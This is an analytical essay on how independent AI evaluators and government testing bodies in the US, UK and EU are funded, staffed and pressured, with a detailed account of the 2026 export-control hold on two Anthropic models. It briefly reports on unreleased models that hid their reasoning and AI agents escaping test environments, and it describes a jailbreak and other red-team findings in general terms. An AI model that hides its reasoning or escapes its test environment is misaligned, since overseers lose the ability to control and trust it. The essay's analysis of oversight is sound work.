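Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, is more hostile and objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of these staff. Those rules may be too strict for a field with so few experts, but friendship could make an evaluator reluctant to embarrass a lab even without a financial tie.

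### Who pays the evaluators

METR has its own funding. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so a lab would find it hard to pressure METR by withholding fees. A smaller evaluator that depends on lab contracts is in a position closer to that of the old Gujarat auditors. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, point out that AI companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public gets to read.

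Kalkar and colleagues discuss separating the payer from the evaluator through a fund that collects money and distributes it to qualified organizations. They don't want the fund to burden taxpayers, so AI developers are the obvious contributors. Like Gujarat's central pool, such a fund would probably achieve little if each lab could still choose its own evaluator.

A fund also can't give evaluators access. METR's main weakness is that Anthropic can end the arrangement, and only a law could change that. Illinois has passed one that requires large frontier developers to have yearly independent audits from 2028. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets evaluators earn an official designation but does not require any company to use them.

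### Shares, votes and donations

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the company ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). Staff whose shares had been hard to sell could now follow their market price.

The earlier table assumed that a delay would reduce the value of a researcher's equity by 2 percent, and Anthropic's share price soon provided some evidence on this. The shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on the first day and fell below it within a week. On 30 November the company announced its six-week hold, and by 4 December the shares stood about 45 percent above the offer price, as Fortune reported that month. Other news also moved the price, but investors clearly did not treat a six-week delay as a disaster, and an ordinary week's trading was a greater risk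 to the value of a researcher's shares.

A longer hold could be different because Anthropic has committed to spending so much. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that the company entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026. Anthropic needs revenue from new models to pay for these agreements, whatever its staff think about their shares.

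Anthropic's outside shareholders have little power to force a release. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026) explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. A company owned by the seven founders has 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. The trustees have about as little to gain from a release as a government official does, but they normally learn of release decisions afterwards, and Anthropic can amend the Trust's powers.

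Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that other employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company had promised to match. These pledges weaken the financial motive less than they appear to. If a delay would cost a researcher $100,000 in share value and the researcher has pledged 80 percent of the shares, the personal loss is only $20,000. But if the researcher cares just as much about the $80,000 a charity would lose, the motive to avoid the delay is as strong as it was before the pledge. Someone who plans to fund AI safety research with the money may care about the share price even more than a colleague who plans to keep it.

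### Doubts about unreleased models

Five days after the listing, Mills (2026), in *Scoop — AI employees sound alarm*, reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult or impossible to control in tests and sometimes hid their reasoning. Some thought the problems could be solved, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

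Several safety staff feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back a release even at a cost, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. Some staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. A company could hold back a release for years and still be exposed to the danger if its employees relied on the model every day.

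The report is good evidence that owning equity had not stopped everyone from speaking. The sources at Anthropic were talking about the company's most valuable future products in the week its shares began trading. But they spoke anonymously, and we can't tell from two dozen people, not all of them employees, what proportion of the thousands of staff agreed with them. People with strong worries are also more likely to talk to a reporter.

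Anthropic announced its six-week hold six days after the article. Staff concern may have contributed, but Amodei had argued for a slower pace since September, and there is no public account of who persuaded whom. Lab leaders do sometimes stop work when their staff find a serious problem. Both companies had also paused some of their evaluations that summer, according to PBS, after AI agents got out of test environments.

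### How much leverage lab staff have

The earlier table uses an assumed loss of $3 million for a lab researcher who is dismissed. The loss might be a tenth of that for someone a rival would hire on similar terms within weeks, as Anthropic hired Leike. With the other numbers unchanged, the threshold for objecting falls from $1.6 million to $250,000, which is half the protected government tester's threshold. Equity then makes up 40 percent of the threshold instead of about 6 percent, so it matters more for staff who would lose little by being dismissed.

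These numbers are invented, and they overstate some researchers' job prospects. Another lab might hesitate to hire someone whom OpenAI had publicly accused of mishandling information. Researchers also lose their unvested shares when their job ends, however quickly they find another.

Lab staff can also object earlier than government testers. A researcher who finds a fault during training can ask for a fix before anyone has set a launch date, when a delay would disrupt little and few executives have committed themselves. By the time a government tester receives the model, the company may already have scheduled the announcement.

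Lab staff have the most influence when they act together. The letter of November 2023 worked because OpenAI could not have replaced 700 people, and a similar threat over a dangerous release would probably work too. If all the staff of a government testing agency resigned, they would not delay a release unless the law required their approval. As far as is publicly known, though, no large group of lab employees has threatened to leave unless their company held back a model.

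Money is one possible reason, and another is the belief Coxon described, that a less careful competitor will build the same thing if they stop. A researcher who believes this may think a long hold makes the world less safe, and would keep working even without shares, so taking away their equity would do little to make them object.

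## The US government's AI testing center

Staff at CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing center, get no equity from their employer, so they lose no money when a release is delayed. The pressure on them comes mostly from the government, which since early 2025 has threatened most of their jobs, replaced their director twice in one year and told the center to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models.

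### From "safety" to "innovation"

The department set up the center as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction. It started with borrowed staff and no budget line, so most of the people it later hired were new to their jobs. New federal employees serve a probationary period, when agencies can dismiss them much more easily. In early 2025 virtually everyone at the institute was on probation, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025).

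On the first day of President Trump's second term, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the federal workforce, suggested in a memo that agencies consider firing probationary employees. In February Axios reported that the administration was targeting the institute in these firings. It was unclear whether officials disliked the institute's work or had started with the people who were easiest to fire. Vice President JD Vance had just told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. The staff ultimately kept their jobs, and OPM added a paragraph to its memo saying it was not directing agencies to fire anyone.

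Even if the threat had nothing to do with AI, it exposed a weakness that other new testing agencies could share. Their experts are recent hires, so they can have the least legal protection while the agency is still building its reputation.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and said they would no longer limit innovators. But ExecutiveGov reported that the center would still write security guidance, help industry develop voluntary standards and evaluate models for national security risks.

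The center's current mission, according to NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The center therefore both tests American companies' products and defends those companies' interests abroad. The FAA had a similar conflict when Congress required it to promote aviation as well as regulate it.

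### Three heads in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run the center. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. A department official told Mitchell that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

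Burns's removal shows that a director can lose the job because of where they used to work. It does not show that the government punishes testers for what they find, because Burns had no time to object to anything. Having worked at an AI lab did not in itself disqualify someone, since Paul Christiano, who used to work at OpenAI, was still the center's head of AI safety in July.

At CAISI, the White House's quarrel with Anthropic seems to have mattered more than leniency, the usual worry about the revolving door. Elizabeth Kelly, who headed the institute under Biden, later went to work for Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government*, lists her hiring among the moves that antagonized the administration.

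Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department told Mills that it had always meant his appointment to be temporary. In a letter to Lutnick, Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) cited reports that the White House had ousted both men, but there is no good public evidence that anyone forced Fall out.

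Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by November. Raman also runs the rest of NIST, so a tester in a dispute with a company or a minister can turn only to a part-time head.

### The order to stop publishing

In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out a new executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. At the time, concern was growing that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

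In May, the department had already removed from its website an announcement about agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The center had publicized the agreements in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The department gave no reason for the removal, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. Some federal officials had questioned early access to models because foreign spies might target it.

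The security argument for the pause has some merit, since a detailed report on how to break a model's safeguards would help anyone who wanted to break them. But CAISI can publish its conclusions without its methods, as it did in July, when it and UK AISI reported that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had not stopped the model from attempting offensive cyber operations. CAISI also released an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, a week after news of the pause. The pause was therefore not total, but these two exceptions were both for foreign models.

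Politicians from both parties objected. In a letter published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Republican Senator Ted Budd pointed out that the center's reports had warned businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Khanna complained that even the center's work on Chinese models now left out results on propaganda and censorship. Under Trump's own AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to research both topics and publish the results where appropriate.

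Publishing matters more to CAISI than it would to the FDA, because CAISI cannot block anything. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that nobody in the federal government or at the labs is legally required to listen to it. A published finding can at least reach customers, journalists and Congress. In the earlier table, the protected government tester had a one-in-50 chance of changing the decision (q) and a $500,000 threshold for objecting. If losing the right to publish cut that chance to one in 200, the threshold would rise to $2 million, above the lab researcher's $1.6 million, even though the tester's job would be just as safe. These numbers are invented, but they show how a government can discourage objections without threatening anyone.

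### Closer to the White House

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News, reported that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The sources were two former officials, who asked for anonymity to avoid repercussions for current staff. Some critics worried that the White House would politicize the center's decisions, and that its findings might be altered or muted to please the tech industry. With publication paused, outsiders would find it hard to tell if that happened.

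Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, both of which it needs. Congress gives it $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI. Transformer also counts a $10 million loan spread over two years, which brings this year's total to about $15 million. It puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times that. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff as the center.

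The arrangement would make objections more likely only if it raised q, the chance that an objection changes the decision, by a larger factor than f, the chance of losing the job for objecting. Suppose that a tester who reports to the White House has a one-in-ten chance of changing a decision instead of one in fifty, but is also five times as likely to lose the job for objecting. The two effects cancel out, and the threshold stays at $500,000. Burns's removal suggests that directors do risk losing their jobs this way, but there is no comparable public case involving a tester.

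The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. It said that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI) and had commissioned a report on the risks. According to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), the force has no statutory authority. One of its four leaders is Emil Michael, a Pentagon official who had publicly called Amodei a liar with a "God-complex". Another is Scott Kupor, the director of OPM, who also oversees a change that makes thousands of federal employees easier to fire.

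### Schedule Policy/Career

Most career federal employees can appeal a dismissal, demotion or suspension to an independent body, the Merit Systems Protection Board. On 3 June 2026 Trump signed an order that moved about 8,000 of them into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, which takes away that right. McKenzie (2026) writes in *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles* that the change makes it much easier for agencies to fire them.

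They can also no longer take whistleblower complaints to the independent Office of Special Counsel. Their complaints now go to their own agency's general counsel, Defense One (2026) reports. An official in this category who believed that the Commerce Department had suppressed a safety finding would have to complain to the department's own lawyers. A lab employee who assesses critical safety risks, by contrast, can go to the state attorney general under California's SB 53.

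In the order, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump argues that an elected president must be able to remove officials who influence policy if they perform badly or misbehave. He adds that only a quarter of federal supervisors think they could remove someone who seriously underperformed. Kupor said the category would involve no "loyalty tests" and would not interfere with whistleblower protections, according to E&E News' *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers*. But the 11 federal employees interviewed for E&E News' *Trump rattles federal workforce with latest order* saw it as a way to put political pressure on managers.

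In *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, Bednar (2026) analyzed the list of more than 4,800 positions attached to the order. About 97 percent are at or above the top grade of the main federal pay scale. The administration had originally expected to cover 50,000 employees. Bednar, a law professor who opposes the change, suspects the administration began with senior staff because including them is easiest to defend in court, and would add others if it won. An official denied any current plans to add job titles, according to FEDagent's *Federal Workforce Shift Begins as 8,000 Positions Move into Schedule Policy/Career*.

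The legal dispute is partly about what the law means by a "policy-determining" or "policy-making" position. Unions and advocacy groups also argue that job protection is a kind of property that the government cannot take away without notice and a hearing. Their lawsuits were pending in June. Bednar thinks lower courts might block the change but expects the lawsuits to fare worse at the Supreme Court.

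The new category covers few CAISI staff, if any. The order's entry for NIST lists only four job descriptions, all for policy advisors, and does not mention CAISI or anyone who tests models. CAISI's testers therefore still have the ordinary protections once they finish their trial period. They could lose those protections in a later round, since the current list already includes epidemiologists and physicians at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

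The order covers many more jobs at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. The bureau's entry lists more than two dozen job descriptions, many of them for export policy analysts and their supervisors. Nine days after the order, Lutnick used export controls to take two AI models off the market.

### How the government stopped two models

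On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already tense. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations for access to the earlier Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having links to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release.

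The immediate cause was that researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak) and told Anthropic about it. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials that he had scheduled for another purpose. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy had stressed his concern about every lab's models and had not singled out Anthropic's.

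Bessent does not oversee AI testing, but he had led the response to Mythos because hackers could use it to attack the financial system. On 12 June the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and Bessent told Amodei that this was "a bad decision", according to a Politico report that Kahn cites.

Lutnick then sent the letter imposing export controls. A US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that he was acting at Trump's direction. US export rules treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even within the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by 10 p.m. When Amodei called Lutnick to say that the order would have this effect, Lutnick told him that was the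 goal.

CAISI had apparently tested the model only days earlier, and Fall had reportedly briefed officials or received a briefing on what it could do. But Transformer describes the center as "peripherally involved" and attributes the decision to a contest for influence among people close to the president. The administration had some technical grounds for acting. The US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests after Amazon's warning, and the NSA, which has its own experts, already wanted controls. But no career safety official is known to have recommended this hold, and the people who ordered it did not need their recommendation.

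### Whether the jailbreak was dangerous

Anthropic objected the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), it said the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases. It said any government power to block models should follow a legal process "grounded in technical facts". Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said it had the government's explicit approval to release Fable.

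Administration officials gave Axios a different account. They said Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen, released the model anyway and at first refused to treat the problem as real. A White House official said innovation was the administration's top priority and that it had never wanted this to happen, but "our hands were tied". A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix the problem.

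Anthropic's later tests support its view of the danger. The Amazon researchers had used Fable to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every model the company tried could write the same code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had billions of dollars at stake, but more than 100 independent cybersecurity experts agreed that other models could already do everything the jailbreak exposed.

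The hold may also have been unlawful. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the government had relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems, and that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Anthropic complied and negotiated, so no court ruled on the question before the government lifted the controls.

### Why the models came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had solved the problem. Axios, citing the US official, reported that CAISI and the NSA told Anthropic its first changes weren't good enough. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The government let selected US organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Some customers were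 without Mythos 5 for two weeks, and everyone was without Fable 5 for nearly three weeks.

So CAISI's testers had little say in starting the hold, but they probably helped to prolong it until Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. They had more influence than their lack of legal power would suggest, but it depended on Lutnick, who had already stopped the models and could wait for their opinion. If he had wanted to restore access a week earlier, the testers could not have prevented it.

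Anthropic adds that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That seems to conflict with the official's account, although a tester could think the safeguards strong overall and still want this gap closed. Anthropic had an interest in quoting the favorable part, but misrepresenting a government agency on the day the controls ended would have been risky.

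Politics also helped to end the hold. Transformer reports that Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, computing power for tests and staff to work alongside government evaluators. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, the fix that came before the hold ended removed very little danger, although a fix is usually a sign that a hold has worked.

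### Political pressure and commercial pressure

Commercial pressure usually favors releasing a model, but political pressure can favor or oppose release. In June 2026, political pressure helped stop Anthropic's models, while other officials in the same administration were pushing for policies friendlier to industry. The two also overlap, since companies lobby and donate to politicians. Kahn reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was the largest donor to Trump's main political fund, while Anthropic refused to flatter the White House.

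Kahn argues that this difference helps explain why the government treated Anthropic much more harshly than OpenAI. But the government also asked OpenAI to hold back the wide release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed, whereas Anthropic had refused to withdraw Fable, so the harsher treatment could reflect the refusal as well as the company's politics. CAISI was also peripheral to the GPT-5.6 decision, according to Transformer.

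Political pressure can therefore make honesty risky even when a model is safe, since a tester may have to report strong safeguards at a company that political leaders dislike. Job protection and a right to publish would help testers report honestly whether leaders want to release a dangerous model or hold back a safe one. A strong wish to prevent harm would help mainly in the first case, and could make a tester too willing to go along with an unjustified hold.

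### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the export controls. The order sets up a process for testing the most advanced models before release, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains.

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
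2. They set a threshold, also classified, above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models meet it.
3. The government asks companies that take part to let it examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they give it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

The order gives the government no power to make a company take part or to block a release. The administration wanted to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure without holding back American innovation. An earlier draft reportedly allowed testers 90 days, longer than the final order does. Each week of delay costs a lab money, so the shorter period makes companies more likely to cooperate, but it leaves testers less time to find a problem and persuade anyone to act on it.

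The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, which do not depend on AI companies for money, should act as independent assessors. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since the order includes none. These changes would take time and resources, but the centers already have secure facilities and experienced staff.

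Other critics doubt that the agencies can do the work. According to the Brennan Center, CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. The center says the NSA escaped steep cuts but went through a politically motivated purge of its leaders. CAISI has experienced testers but only a small part in the process. Some officials told the Wall Street Journal that the order had a new group do work that CAISI was already doing. The White House replied that its AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort". The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* points out that CAISI was also missing from the list of agencies in Gold Eagle, a new program for finding software flaws and managing access to some advanced models.

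The voluntary framework for this testing was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a company that knew them could train its model to pass. But secrecy is harder to justify for the rules on who decides, how long they have and what happens after a bad result, because outsiders who can't see those rules can't tell whether officials have ignored them. Later in September, Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a separate voluntary pact. The administration has not said how it will check that they comply.

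### Proposals to give CAISI a legal basis

No law sets out CAISI's current duties, so a hostile administration could take them away. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that a House committee considered in June, would write them into law and raise the center's funding to $20 million. The draft Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million and have the center license private organizations that audit AI models. Companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

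Transformer reports that some members of Congress have also discussed moving the center out of the Commerce Department, because the department's main job is to promote economic growth. The Energy Department, one alternative, has national security expertise but also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. A move could reduce the conflict between testing companies and helping them grow, but the center would still answer to a member of the president's cabinet. A law requiring the center to publish its findings would protect its independence more directly, while still allowing cabinet secretaries to overrule the testers in public.

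## The UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office

UK AISI has more money and staff than CAISI, its American counterpart, but no legal power over AI companies. The EU AI Office has had such power since 2 August 2026, though it probably has fewer people who can test a model. If authority matters as much as the earlier cases suggest, EU officials should be better placed to hold back a release, even though UK AISI's testers have more practice at finding dangers.

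### Who joined UK AISI, and why

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute in November 2023 at a summit on AI safety. By May 2026 it had £360 million of government money and about 100 employees, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprint of a New York Times article. Its staff came from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously a senior AI official at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

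Many of the staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies. Some call the job a government "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. If testers behave like the credit-rating analysts who went easier on companies in the year before they left, they are most likely to be lenient near the end of their tour.

Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the institute and chairs it, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023. By May 2026 it was expected to soon be worth $900 billion, 225 times as much, although new investors would have diluted an early stake. Hogarth clearly made a financial sacrifice, whereas a recruit may have had no better-paid offer. Selling the shares also removed his financial reason to treat Anthropic leniently.

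Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined in April 2024. His main argument in *Why I joined AISI* is that most people at the labs mean well, but market forces put them under "constant pressure to prioritise speed over caution". He thinks many approaches to AI safety would work if researchers had enough time, and that governments can help companies coordinate to give them that time. He also expected to have more influence at the institute than in a lab, and all but one of the people he consulted agreed that the institute was the better choice.

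Irving describes a race in which well-meaning people hurry because their competitors do, and Jacob Coxon made much the same point when he resigned from Anthropic. Irving's argument therefore doesn't depend on civil servants having better motives. A body that tests several companies' models can tell a government how the models compare, which no lab researcher can do. But testing does not slow the companies down, so they would still have to agree to wait, or someone would have to make them.

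### How the institute tests a model

The institute ran its best-known test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. That test and the institute's work on ChatGPT show how the process usually goes.

1. **Access.** The company decides whether to share a model. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to get Mythos for safety testing. Companies do not tell its researchers how they train their models.
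2. **Time.** No British law sets a minimum testing period, so the company also decides how long the testers have before the launch.
3. **Testing.** One exercise is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. The institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much more quickly. A separate "red team" tries to break a model's safeguards, sometimes by sending it thousands of automated prompts.
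4. **Response.** The red team gives its results to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. In the spring of 2026 the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest version of ChatGPT.
5. **Publication.** The institute published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. It keeps much of its other research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies.

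*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the UK AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, says companies strengthen their systems in response. However, no company is known to have delayed a release because of the institute's findings. Anthropic had already decided to restrict Mythos when the institute published its results. The testers may have influenced that decision in private, but there is no public evidence that they did.

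A minister told the House of Lords that the institute also had Anthropic's Fable model before its release in June, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Soon after the release, Amazon's researchers found a way around some of the model's safeguards. It is unclear whether the British testers had seen the same weakness. If they had, they could only have told Anthropic and their own government. Anthropic's later tests suggest that the weakness was not very dangerous, so missing it would not have been a serious failure.

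### Depending on goodwill

A company that dislikes the institute's report can withhold its next model. As an invented example, suppose the institute expects to test ten more models from a company, and a harsh public report has a one-in-five chance of ending the arrangement. By publishing, the institute would lose two future tests on average, so the publicity would have to do more good than those two tests. A private warning is much less risky and may still get the flaw fixed. Even a tester with no financial stake could therefore become cautious in public.

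The institute has been fairly blunt in public. It reports finding major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Claude and Google's Gemini, and Davies told a newspaper how quickly his team got past ChatGPT's safeguards. But because the institute reports gaps in all the models, no single company has much reason to take offense. When the red team got a recipe for anthrax from a chatbot in front of a reporter, The New York Times agreed not to name the model for safety reasons, which also spared the company embarrassment.

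The institute lost access in September 2026, though apparently not because of anything it had published. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model without submitting it, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Later that month, there were reports that OpenAI would also withhold a model from the institute.

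In October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release, but had since reversed the request (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). The request probably explains at least some of the missing models. If so, the institute's access depends on the US government as well as the companies, and a British tester can do nothing to keep either cooperating except perhaps avoid antagonizing them.

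A law requiring companies to submit their models would remove most of this problem, but the British government has not promised one. In July 2025 a member of parliament asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. The minister did not commit to this and argued that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Parallel Parliament records a similar answer in October, when a member of the Lords asked about binding regulatory functions.

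### A new name and an agreement with Anthropic

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its work on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

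Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, interpreted the change as part of a British effort to align with Trump. He also reported that the institute no longer seemed to be working on AI's effects on society or the danger of losing control of it, which turned out to be largely wrong. The institute later published research on how chatbots change people's political opinions, and it studies whether models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Its mission narrowed less than critics feared, but a minister was able to change it without legislation.

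At the same time, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using Claude in public services, and said it would seek similar partnerships with other AI companies. The AI Security Institute says it is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the department Kyle ran, and that it has its own research agreement with Google DeepMind.

A minister who wants Anthropic's help with public services may not welcome a report that the company's latest model is unsafe, a conflict similar to those at the FAA and CAISI. There is no public evidence that British ministers have suppressed a finding about a partner company. The institute's critical results on Claude came out after the agreement, a modest sign that the partnership has not silenced it.

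### What the EU can order

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The EU's AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, wherever they are based. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Office's main powers, which become more severe at each step.

1. The Commission can request information, such as technical documents and reports on a model's risks.
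2. It can evaluate the model, using its own staff or independent experts, and demand access to it.
3. It can require the company to reduce a risk. In an extreme case, it can restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
4. It can fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 percent would be more than €9 billion.

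In The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*, a lawyer explains that the EU can fine an AI company just for refusing to provide information or blocking an evaluation. If a company refuses a request from UK AISI, the institute can only ask again.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. Testers can demand the same access as the company's own employees, including access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. They can also make the company switch off logs that would reveal what they are testing. Independent experts have to declare their interests, and the Commission must consider any contracts they had with AI companies in the previous 12 months. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which have agreements with AI companies, might therefore find it hard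 to qualify.

The same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that a company has broken the Act. This is the closest the EU comes to the FDA's power over drugs. But an AI company, unlike a drug company, can release its product in Europe without waiting for approval, unless the Commission stops it. The Commission has to produce the evidence, much as Thiokol's engineers felt they had to prove that the Challenger's boosters would fail.

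AI Office staff investigate, but the Commission has the legal power to impose a fine or restrict a model. National governments nominate the commissioners, including Henna Virkkunen, who is responsible for technology. So a tester who thinks a model is too dangerous to release still has to persuade political superiors. The Commission can also close a case in return for binding promises to reduce a risk. That could fix a problem sooner than a long legal fight, but it gives the company a chance to bargain.

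The EU's powers may also help lab staff. The Commission can interview a company's employees during an investigation and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*. A researcher whose bosses ignore a warning could take it to the Commission, which can restrict the model, so staff objections should be more likely to succeed.

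### Staff on one-year contracts

The AI Office has more than 140 employees, but most of them work on other parts of the law. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that more than 40 were in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The AI safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit together had 71 people in August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Commission expected to add about 40 in 2027, which would still leave the total well below the 160 that the think tank Pour Demain recommends for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

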